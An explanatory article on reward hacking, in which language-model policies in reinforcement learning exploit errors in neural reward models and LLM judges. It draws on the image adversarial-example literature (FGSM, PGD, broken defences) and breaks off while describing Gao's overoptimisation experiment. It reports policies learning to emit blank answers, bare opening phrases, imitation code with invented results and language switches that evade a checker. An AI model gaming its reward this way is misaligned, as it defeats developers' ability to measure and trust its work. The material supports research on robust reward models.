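# Adversarial inputs that fool language models used as reward models and judges in training

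## How a model's verdict becomes a training signal

Large language models are programs that produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain one on a very large body of text, then usually train it further with reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes responses to prompts, each response receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more likely. The model being trained is usually called the policy.

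In much of this work, the reward comes from another pretrained language model. A reward model is trained to give a response a numerical score that stands in for human preference. A judge is a language model prompted or fine-tuned to give its verdict in text. Both make mistakes, and some responses score well although they are wrong, useless or even blank. An input found by search or designed to cause a mistake is called an adversarial example. In ordinary use, a rare mistake of this sort is a nuisance. In training, the policy can learn to produce the responses that trigger it, because the algorithm raises the probability of whatever scored well. The result is reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises without the work getting better.

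### Why a model gives the reward

People are too slow to judge everything a policy does in training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained policies to control simulated robots and play Atari games. They judged direct human feedback "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Instead, they had people compare pairs of clips one or two seconds long, fitted a network to predict which clip a person would prefer, and trained the policy on its predictions. People then had to give feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions.

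Training a language model takes far more scoring than that. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a training run of 10,400 steps with 512 responses in each. One labeller reading a response a minute would need more than forty working years to read all of the roughly 5.3 million responses.

DeepSeek graded that run with fixed rules. A program compared the final answer to a maths problem with the known one, or ran submitted code against tests. Such rules take little compute and are hard to manipulate with flattering language, but they can reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. A checker that compares strings, for example, may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that rule-based checkers recognise on average 86 to 93% of correct maths answers but only 35 to 58% of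 correct answers to general science questions. Fixed rules like these can't grade an essay or a piece of advice.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) still uses rules and tests to score tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the policy network itself judges responses against a rubric (a list of criteria), and reinforcement learning trains its judging too. The company was warier a year earlier, when the *DeepSeek-R1* team had seen policies hack neural reward models in large runs. The team therefore did not use such models for reasoning tasks, and in the second stage of reinforcement learning it applied the preference-based reward only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

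### The reward model, the judge and the objective

To build a reward model, developers take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer, which turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token, with one that outputs a single number. They start from a pretrained model because, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) explains, the scorer has to understand language before it can score text. Then they collect people's comparisons of responses. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, about 40 contractors supplied the human data, and labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt.

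The standard training loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. Take one comparison from a dataset $D$, and let $s_1$ be the reward model's score for the response that people preferred and $s_2$ its score for the one they rejected. The difference between the two scores gives a predicted probability that a person prefers the first response,

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)}},$$

and training minimises the loss $-\log p$, averaged over all the comparisons in $D$. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points gives an estimate of who will win. If the scores are equal, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. A gap of 2 in the right direction gives a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13; the same gap in the wrong direction costs 2.13. Only differences count, so adding a constant to every score changes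 nothing. And the loss constrains the scores only on pairs in $D$. For a response unlike anything the labellers saw, the score is an extrapolation.

A judge needs no such dataset, though developers often fine-tune one anyway. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the judge used on questions with known answers as a function

$$J(q, a^*, o) \rightarrow \{\text{YES}, \text{NO}\},$$

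where $q$ is the question, $a^*$ the reference answer and $o$ the policy's response. YES becomes a reward of 1 and NO a reward of 0. Other judges work without a reference. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, give a wider definition that takes in judges which score one response, compare two, or rank a longer list.

Whichever scorer supplies $R$, the policy $\pi_\phi$ commonly trains on an objective with two terms:

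$$\max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P,\,y\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot|x)}\left[R(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\phi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\right].$$

The first term is the average reward over prompts from a distribution $P$. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the policy before reinforcement learning. The InstructGPT team added it to mitigate overoptimisation, in which the measured reward keeps rising while true quality falls. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains that the penalty might help because it keeps the policy's responses similar to those the reward model was trained on.

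How much protection does that buy? The objective has an exact solution, which *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes as an exponential tilting of the reference model:

$$\pi^*(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reward model overrates a response by one point, the error multiplies that response's weight by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Underrating a good response by one point only makes it rare. Real runs stop well short of this optimum, and some algorithms rescale the reward, so the formula is only a rough guide to them. But the coefficients in use are small. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty came to measure drift from a recent policy rather than from the original model.

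### One false positive in a group of eight

*DeepSeekMath* introduced the algorithm that both later DeepSeek models used, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. For each prompt the policy samples a group of $G$ responses, and each response gets an advantage, which is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the response and a negative one lowers it.

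Suppose a judge scores eight responses to a hard maths problem, giving 1 to those it accepts and 0 to those it rejects. It rejects seven honest attempts with wrong answers and accepts an empty response, so the mean reward is 0.125. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard deviation of such rewards as $\sqrt{\frac{k}{N}(1-\frac{k}{N})}$ when $k$ of $N$ responses succeed, which is about 0.33 here. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. The empty response therefore gets an advantage of $0.875/0.33$, or about +2.65, and each of the others gets about −0.38.

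Advantages in a group sum to zero, so the one accepted response carries as much weight as the seven rejected ones together. The negative updates are spread over seven different mistakes, while the positive update reinforces a single response. If the accepted response is empty, its only token is the end marker, so its whole advantage of +2.65 goes into training the policy to stop immediately.

The next groups will then probably contain more empty responses. The arithmetic changes as they spread:

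| Accepted responses out of 8 | Advantage of each accepted response | Advantage of each rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none rejected |

In the last row, the judge accepts every answer, so all rewards are equal and give no gradient. Only the KL penalty still pulls the policy back toward the reference model. A correct answer at this stage earns 1, the same as the blank answers in its group, so the reward does not favor it over them.

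A false negative, a correct answer that the judge rejects, does less harm than a false positive, although the formula is symmetrical. If the judge accepts seven correct answers and wrongly rejects an eighth, the eighth gets −2.65, but the update still favours the other seven correct answers. If two of the eight answers are correct and the judge rejects one, the other gets +2.65. If the judge rejects the only correct answer in the group, all eight rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. A false negative therefore wastes a prompt or discourages one style of correct answer, and the policy can usually learn another style that passes.

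Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by planting errors in a checker for arithmetic problems whose true answers they knew. In one run the checker rejected every answer written in English, which at the start meant nearly all the correct ones. Training started slowly but then progressed, with one policy switching to Chinese and another padding its answers with repetitive words that confused the language detector. False positives did more harm. When the checker accepted any response containing the name of a certain programming language, the policy learned to write imitation code with an invented result. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of correct answers ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a sound checker. When the trigger was a polite opening word, the share stalled at 64.3%.

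The difference between the two triggers lies in what came along with them. Egashira and colleagues measure this by the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$,

$$C(t)=\mathrm{mean}\,\{A^*(y) : y \text{ contains } t\},$$

where $y$ runs over the sampled responses and $A^*$ is the advantage each would have had under a perfect checker. Polite openers sat comfortably beside correct arithmetic; imitation code did not. Common triggers with a negative $C(t)$ led to collapse, while rare ones with a negative $C(t)$ tended to die out. The error rate before training was a poor guide. A checker that accepted answers slightly off on one side of the true value did more damage than one that accepted them on both sides, although it made fewer mistakes to begin with.

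Random errors have a different effect because they give the policy no pattern to learn. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models this case and finds that learning continues as long as the true positive rate, the share of correct answers accepted, exceeds the false positive rate, the share of wrong or empty answers accepted. A judge that accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones would slow learning but not reverse it. Some real checkers seem to make errors that are close to random. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) followed policies in three model families trained on programming tasks with lax tests, and the share of wrong programs that passed did not grow. So false positives do damage when the policy can reproduce them at will. For checks that can only catch failures, Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, use a method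 that makes rejected responses less likely and leaves accepted ones alone. They report gains in code, logic and maths.

### Counterexamples and who finds them

A counterexample is an input that the reward model or judge scores highly although its true quality is low. To say "true quality" one needs a gold standard, some better evaluator such as a person, a known answer or a stronger model. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a definition with two responses $A$ and $B$ to the same prompt:

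$$R(x,A)>R(x,B)\quad\text{while}\quad R_{\text{gold}}(x,A)<R_{\text{gold}}(x,B).$$

The reward model or judge ranks $A$ above $B$, and the gold standard ranks $B$ above $A$. This can happen by chance when the two responses are nearly alike, so in some experiments Bukharin and colleagues also require $A$ to score above average with the reward model and more than 1.96 standard deviations below average with the gold standard. A judge that answers only YES or NO often gives both responses the same reward, so it ranks neither above the other. For that case, *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes a one-response version, the silent false positive, in which the checker accepts an incorrect response.

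Gold standards have their own errors. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a good part of the disagreement between any reward model and any one person reflects differences among people rather than errors by the model.

Some counterexamples come from outside attackers, who add text to a piece of work to sway the judge and get a better score, for example to gain a place on a leaderboard. Al Masoud and colleagues treat such attacks as a separate class in the security literature, and they are the kind of counterexample that most closely resembles the small perturbations that fool image classifiers. Others come from testers, who look for faults in order to fix them. Bukharin and colleagues trained a second language model to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores low, and *Before the Model Learns the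 Bug* describes probing checkers with generated inputs before any training starts. Testers need a gold standard, or a reasonable substitute, to tell whether a counterexample is real.

The third finder is the policy, which has no access to the judge's code and no goal of deceiving anyone. In the example of the eight responses, sampling and subtraction were enough. The policy only has to produce the counterexample occasionally. If one response in a thousand is empty, a run with 512 responses per step will produce an empty one about every second step. A string of gibberish found by a tester's brute-force search may fool the same judge just as well but never matter in training, because the policy would almost never write it. A policy that samples millions of responses will also trigger mistakes by the judge that no tester thought to look for.

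### Agreement on ordinary outputs

Developers usually vet a judge or reward model with a static test, in which they compare its verdicts with the gold standard on a fixed set of responses. The measured accuracy depends on which responses are in the set. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that training applies the reward model only to the policy's own outputs, so a benchmark built from other outputs may mislead.

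A judge that grades every ordinary answer correctly but accepts every blank one is 99.99% accurate on a test set where one answer in 10,000 is blank. If a policy trained against this judge learns to write only blank answers, the unchanged judge's accuracy on the policy's answers is zero.

Actual judges show a milder form of the same split. Zhao and colleagues note that language-model judges often agree with people more than 80% of the time. They also report that strong open models accepted a stock opening phrase with no answer after it in as many as 60 to 90% of cases. They discovered this weakness when a policy in training collapsed into writing little else. Few people would put such responses in a test set, since no competent model produces them. An average over ordinary outputs also counts every error equally, while the exponential weighting in the KL-regularised objective gives most weight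 to errors at the top of the scale.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) tested how well its static benchmark predicts a reward model's performance in two uses. The scores were good predictors of how well a reward model picks the best of several finished responses. In reinforcement learning, performance also depended on whether the policy and the reward model descended from the same base model, which accuracy scores don't capture. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker without reference answers that caught 68% of wrong responses from a weak model and 17% from a stronger one. They add that nobody has yet directly measured how far static tests understate the problem during reinforcement learning.

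Training does not always inflate the reward above true accuracy. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge's estimated probability that an answer is correct as the reward, adjusted beforehand to match how often such answers are correct. Over 25,600 responses from a small policy, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy and never rose above it. That run lasted 100 steps, though, and in some of the runs in Gupta and Joshi's survey the reward diverged from true accuracy only at around step 250 or 450.

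## Adversarial examples in image classifiers

Years before language models graded answers, researchers in image recognition found that a model can score well on ordinary inputs and still fail on inputs found by a search. An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and gives a probability to each label on a fixed list. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that such networks labelled correctly and changed them by amounts too small for a person to notice, until the networks gave a wrong label chosen in advance, such as "ostrich" for pictures of quite different things.

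They found these pictures by optimisation. Take an image $x$ with $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label $t$. In the notation of a review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the task is to find the nearest image $x'$ that the classifier $C$ labels $t$:

$$\text{minimise } \|x-x'\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x')=t,\; x'\in[0,1]^m.$$

The smallest change to an image $x$ that makes a network give it a chosen label $t$ is hard to find directly, so Szegedy and colleagues minimised $c\|x-x'\|_2^2+\mathcal{L}(\theta,x',t)$, where $x'$ is the changed image. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when a network with parameters $\theta$ gives $t$ a high probability, and the constant $c$ sets the weight on keeping $x'$ close to $x$. They varied $c$ to get the closest image that still fooled the network. The search was slow because a general-purpose optimiser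 had to run afresh for every image.

Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design, and even networks trained on separate images. This was surprising because, if each network had its own accidental flaws, an image tuned to one network should not have fooled another. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in small "pockets" of the space of images, which random sampling would almost never hit but which are close to nearly every real image.

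### Many small changes in the same direction

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler cause. A linear classifier computes a score $w^\top x$, the sum of each input multiplied by its weight. Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation $\eta$ and may shift each input by at most $\epsilon$. The score then changes by $w^\top\eta$. That change is largest when every shift has the same sign as its weight, so the best choice is $\eta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, and

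$$w^\top\eta=\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=\epsilon m n,$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ now stands for the average size of a weight.

A grey picture 100 pixels square has 10,000 inputs. If the weights have an average size of 0.1, shifting each input by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by $10{,}000\times0.01\times0.1=10$, although each pixel contributes only 0.001 on average. If the shifts had random signs and all the weights were of size 0.1, most of the shifts would cancel and the score would typically change by about 0.1, a hundred times less. Random camera noise can therefore leave a classifier's decision unchanged while a deliberate change of the same size alters it. Larger pictures make the attack easier because the total change in the score grows with the number of pixels, while the shift to each pixel stays the same.

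Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they come close, because designers choose components that behave almost linearly and so are easy to train. The attack carries over in a few steps. Let $J(\theta,x,y)$ be the training cost, which is high when the network gives the true label $y$ a low probability. Near $x$, the cost is roughly

$$J(\theta,x+\eta,y)\approx J(\theta,x,y)+\eta^\top g,\qquad g=\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y).$$

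The attacker wants $\eta^\top g=\sum_i\eta_i g_i$ as large as possible with every $|\eta_i|\le\epsilon$. Each term depends on one pixel only, so each can be maximised by itself, and the answer is $\eta_i=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$. Putting the pixels back together gives the fast gradient sign method:

$$\eta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The attack uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image's pixels. Backpropagation, which training uses to compute the gradient with respect to the parameters, computes this one in a single pass, so the attack needs no search.

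The best-known example is a photograph that GoogLeNet, an object-recognition network, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Shifting the pixel values by $\epsilon=0.007$, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, made the network label it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The two images look the same to a person.

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a much larger shift of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. People can still read the altered digits easily, but a simple linear classifier got 99.9% of them wrong. A maxout network, which is a type of deep network, misclassified about 1% of the unaltered digits and 89.4% of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes on the altered digits.

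The method took so little computation that they could also generate altered digits throughout training and have the network learn from them. Their adversarial training gave equal weight to the loss on ordinary digits and the loss on digits newly altered to fool the current version of the network. The error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The error rate on ordinary digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and then to an average of 0.78% after they enlarged the network. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving error rates on altered digits of 86.2% and 90.4% in two versions of the test, as expected if the effects of random changes mostly cancel out. The adversarially trained network was still badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 81.4% on the altered digits it misclassified.

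The linear account also explains why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. A perturbation works if it points roughly along the gradient and is large enough, so adversarial examples fill broad regions rather than small pockets. Networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so a perturbation that fools one tends to fool the other. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues took digits altered to fool the maxout network and ran them through two other classifiers. Where both models erred, the linear classifier chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs near stored points and is far less linear, did so 54.3% of the time. They attributed a large share of the mistakes, though not all, to linearity. Averaging the predictions of twelve networks barely helped, as the error rate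 was still 91.1% when the attack targeted all twelve.

### Patterns that predict well and mean nothing to people

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to average zero. With two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it goes with the label on average, so that $\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]\ge\rho$ for some $\rho>0$. It is robust if it stays useful after the worst allowed change to each image:

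$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma\quad\text{for some }\gamma>0.$$

The shape of an ear is probably robust in this sense. A faint texture that correlates with cats may be useful but not robust, since a small change to the pixels can reverse it. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor the ear over the texture. On this view, the network is right to use the texture, and the result is an error only by human standards.

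In the main experiment, every photograph in a training set was altered very slightly until an ordinary classifier gave it a chosen wrong label, such as "cat" for a dog. The altered photographs and their wrong labels formed a new training set, which would look entirely mislabelled to a person. A fresh network was trained on this set and tested on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it got 63.3% right when the wrong labels were random, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training.

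In a harsher version, each class had one fixed wrong label, so every dog was labelled a cat, for example. A network that learned what people see in those pictures would label real dogs as cats and score close to zero. The trained network scored 43.7%, so the tiny perturbations must have carried patterns that also occur in real photographs and help to classify them.

The linear account predicts neither this result nor a second one from the same work. Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to rebuild the training pictures so that they kept mainly the features that network relied on. Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures produced a fairly robust classifier. Only the data had changed, so near-linear components alone can't explain the result. The feature account also explains transfer, because different networks trained on similar data learn the same brittle patterns. The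 original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the network designs that had learned most from the mislabelled pictures.

Gabriel Goh raised one objection when he showed that a little of the accuracy in the random-label version could come from leaked ordinary visible features. This leakage can't explain the fixed-label version, where visible features point to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and from which a fresh network learns nothing useful. Some adversarial examples are therefore defects of one model, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that their account does not cover every case. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes their conclusion more broadly by examining the features they describe across different ways of training a network.

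Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, wrote that no explanation of adversarial examples had yet won wide acceptance. Their candidate is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then overlap, so activating one also slightly activates others. An attacker can make small changes to many overlapping features that add up to a large false signal in the one that matters, much as small changes to many pixels add up in Goodfellow's account.

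In small artificial networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, more superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. The evidence from a real image network is weaker because Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition there and had to estimate it indirectly. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this explanation to that of Ilyas and colleagues. On synthetic data with features labeled in advance as robust or non-robust, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the non-robust ones, so it had fewer features to represent and needed less superposition.

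The two explanations are more compatible than their titles suggest. Linearity describes how small changes to an image combine into a large effect on the model, and the feature account describes which patterns those changes alter. More data from the same source may repair a quirk of one network, but it will only strengthen a model's reliance on a brittle pattern that does predict the label.

### Training against the worst case

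In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues exposed a weakness in Goodfellow's adversarial training. When they trained networks on large one-step perturbations, the networks learned to recognise that narrow family of altered images but had no resistance to multi-step attacks. Mądry and colleagues also found successful perturbations that pointed against the gradient at the original image. The loss is no longer close to linear over such large perturbations, so the one-step method misses the worst case.

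They began instead from a definition of what a robust model should achieve. Let $S$ be the set of changes open to an attacker, for example every shift of at most 8 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. The goal is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts the parameters to lower the loss under the change the attack finds. If the loss were small for every change in $S$, no allowed attack, known or unknown, could succeed.

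Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it by projected gradient descent, or PGD, which starts from a random point within the limit, takes many small sign steps, and after each one pulls any pixel that has gone too far back inside:

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{k}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{k},y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection back into the allowed set. The loss has many separate peaks, so the researchers tested whether PGD would stop on a low one by restarting it 100,000 times around each of several test images. The peaks it found were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no outliers. The researchers concluded that an attacker using only gradients was unlikely to do much better than PGD.

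On MNIST their network kept 89.3% accuracy against the strongest attack they tried. CIFAR-10 was harder:

| Attack on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One step (fast gradient sign method) | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, made for a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, made for the same network trained normally | 86.0% |

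The last two rows measure transfer. An attacker without access to the network can still do substantial damage with examples made on a copy that had the same adversarial training, but examples made on an ordinary network do almost none. A test that relies on adversarial examples made for other networks can therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

Training for robustness lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures, where the same design reached 95.2% with ordinary training. Robustness also required much larger networks. When Mądry and colleagues trained small ones against PGD, some predicted the same class for every image.

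### Defences that did not last

Few defences other than adversarial training with PGD held up. By 2019, several hundred papers had proposed defences, and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2019) reported in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* that attackers had quickly broken most of them. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later proved ineffective. They note that breaking a single defence no longer counts as a research contribution, so attack papers take on many at a time. Four such papers broke eight, nine, ten and thirteen defences.

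Most of these defences had passed their inventors' own tests. A defender typically tries existing attacks and reports robustness if they fail. But an attack can fail because the defence has made the gradient it depends on unusable, even though the adversarial examples still exist. In a later talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini describes a defence published at a leading security conference that had 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its inventors' own attack was supposed to raise the loss, but accuracy rose to 100% on the images tested. Carlini changed one character in the code so that the attack lowered the loss instead, and accuracy fell to 5%.

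The standard for defences was low from the start. A slide in Carlini's 2019 talk compares the attack success rates that different fields tolerate. Cryptographers aim for a rate of $2^{-128}$ and call a cipher broken at $2^{-127}$. In machine learning, a defence is considered respectable if attacks succeed half the time and broken only if they always succeed.

Standard tests have made it harder to exaggerate a defence's robustness. AutoAttack, from 2020, runs four attacks that don't require the defender to choose any settings. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), AutoAttack's creators re-tested more than 50 defended models and found that many published robust accuracies (accuracies under attack) were more than ten percentage points too high. RobustBench, a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, lists three defences from 2019 and 2020 with robust accuracies of 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00%, although their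 ordinary accuracies are around 90%. AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. It gave one defence a robust accuracy of 18.5%, which a stronger attack reduced to 7.4%, and a 2024 model that would have led the leaderboard with 75.28% fell to 73.10% under an attack adapted to it.

Language models have begun to do some of the work of breaking defences against adversarial examples. The final version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that a group of agents broke 37% of the defences in researchers' own code and 87% of simplified defences written as exercises. In the March 2025 version, the best agent broke 21% of the defences in researchers' own code. The models tested in both versions are now well over a year old.

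### Image robustness in 2025 and 2026

The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, from 2024, labels 93.68% of ordinary pictures correctly and 73.71% under attack. Mądry's method scores 44.04% on the same test, close to the figure its inventors measured. An entry from October 2020 had already reached 65.87%, so the next four years added less than eight points, even though the leading model trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images. Carlini calls this a plateau, after some 9,000 papers on a problem that a five-year-old can solve. With 100 classes instead of ten, the best entry scores 75.22% on ordinary pictures and 42.66% under attack.

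Robust models also lose more accuracy on unaltered images than their papers usually show. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with normally trained counterparts. Against networks of the same design, the robust models were on average about 8 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 14 points less accurate on CIFAR-100. Only two were more accurate than their counterparts, both by less than half a point.

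These scores hold only for the kind of change the test allows, usually a shift of up to 8 out of 255 per pixel. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark that tried nine types of attack at 20 strengths on 16 models. When each model faced the attack that hurt it most, accuracy fell below random guessing. According to work cited in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), the gains from larger models and datasets also seem to level off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images fool people too.

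### What changes for text

An image attack can change every pixel slightly in the direction given by the gradient. Text can't be changed this gradually because there are no intermediate values between tokens. An attacker can still use the gradient to guess which replacement might raise a judge's score, but has to test the guess with whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and no formula as simple as the fast gradient sign method finds the one that fools the judge most.

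An image has perhaps a million continuous values to manipulate and a text offers far fewer choices, which Carlini allows could favour the defender. The worry in that talk is about testing, because Carlini can find out within two days whether an image defence works but doubts that anyone can do the same for a language model. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* notes that larger language models are more accurate but not consistently more robust.

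Text also lacks a good measure of a small change. For images, the limit $\epsilon$ restricts the attacker and also keeps the correct label the same, because a panda with every pixel shifted by 0.007 is still a panda. Researchers can therefore generate millions of adversarial images and hardly ever need a person to label one. In a written answer, adding the word "not" can make a correct statement false, while rewriting every sentence may leave the quality unchanged. Testers thus need a gold standard, rather than a count of edits, to determine whether the judge's verdict should have changed.

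A policy in training writes its whole response and can write anything, rather than starting from a good answer and altering it. The closest precedent in image research is an experiment in which Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained on digits. The network gave some digit a probability above one half for 98.35% of the images, and its average confidence in these mistakes was 92.8%. The researchers could train the network to reject such noise completely, but noise altered by a single gradient step still fooled it. A judge that accepts a blank answer or a bare opening phrase makes the same kind of mistake.

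The KL penalty limits what a policy writes, but it is based on probability, which is a poor guide to quality. Suppose the reference model leaves one response in a thousand empty. A policy that always leaves the response empty has a divergence of $\ln 1000$, about 6.9. At the coefficient of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty is 0.28, while a judge that accepts the empty response gives a reward of 1. A policy that always wrote a brilliant answer that the reference model would almost never write would get a larger penalty.

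In Mądry's terms, training a policy against a fixed judge performs only the maximisation. Retraining a reward model on the counterexamples the policy finds would add the minimisation, but each one would first need a correct label, which image researchers got with almost no extra work.

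## Reward models optimised too far

Six years before InstructGPT, Amodei and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that a trained system has "an adversarial relationship with its reward function", because it can score well by exploiting any flaw in the reward. In their running example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess does best by closing its eyes. They expected that rewards for abstract goals would have to come from neural networks, which adversarial examples can fool. They thought part of the problem was that the reward function stays fixed while the system keeps learning, so they proposed making the reward function an agent that looks for situations the trained system rates highly and a person rates low.

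*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) compares optimising against a learned reward model to attacking an image classifier. When a network learns to maximise a utility score supplied by another network, training pushes it to find errors in the scoring network, just as an attacker looks for errors in a classifier. The paper concludes that learned reward functions need adversarial robustness and regular tests for loopholes.

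Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, had pointed out a limit to the comparison. An attacker can feed a classifier any image, while a robot must create the situation that fools its reward model. A policy that writes text can fool its reward model more easily, because the response it writes is the reward model's input.

None of this work measured how far a policy can push a reward model before the result gets worse.

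### Gao's experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurement of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using models from the GPT-3 series. The experiment is four years old and its models are small by present standards, but its curves are still the usual reference.

The cost of human labels had made it hard to trace how true quality changes during optimisation, because the differences are small and measuring them takes many comparisons. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and defined its score as true quality. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as better. The team trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels and kept the rest for testing.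 They then optimised a policy against each small reward model and tracked the gold score. Researchers reused the design in 2026 to study judges of open-ended writing.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, with no training of the policy at all. The other method was reinforcement learning with an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), mostly with the KL penalty switched off. To put both on one scale, they measured the distance from the initial policy as

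$$d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}.$$

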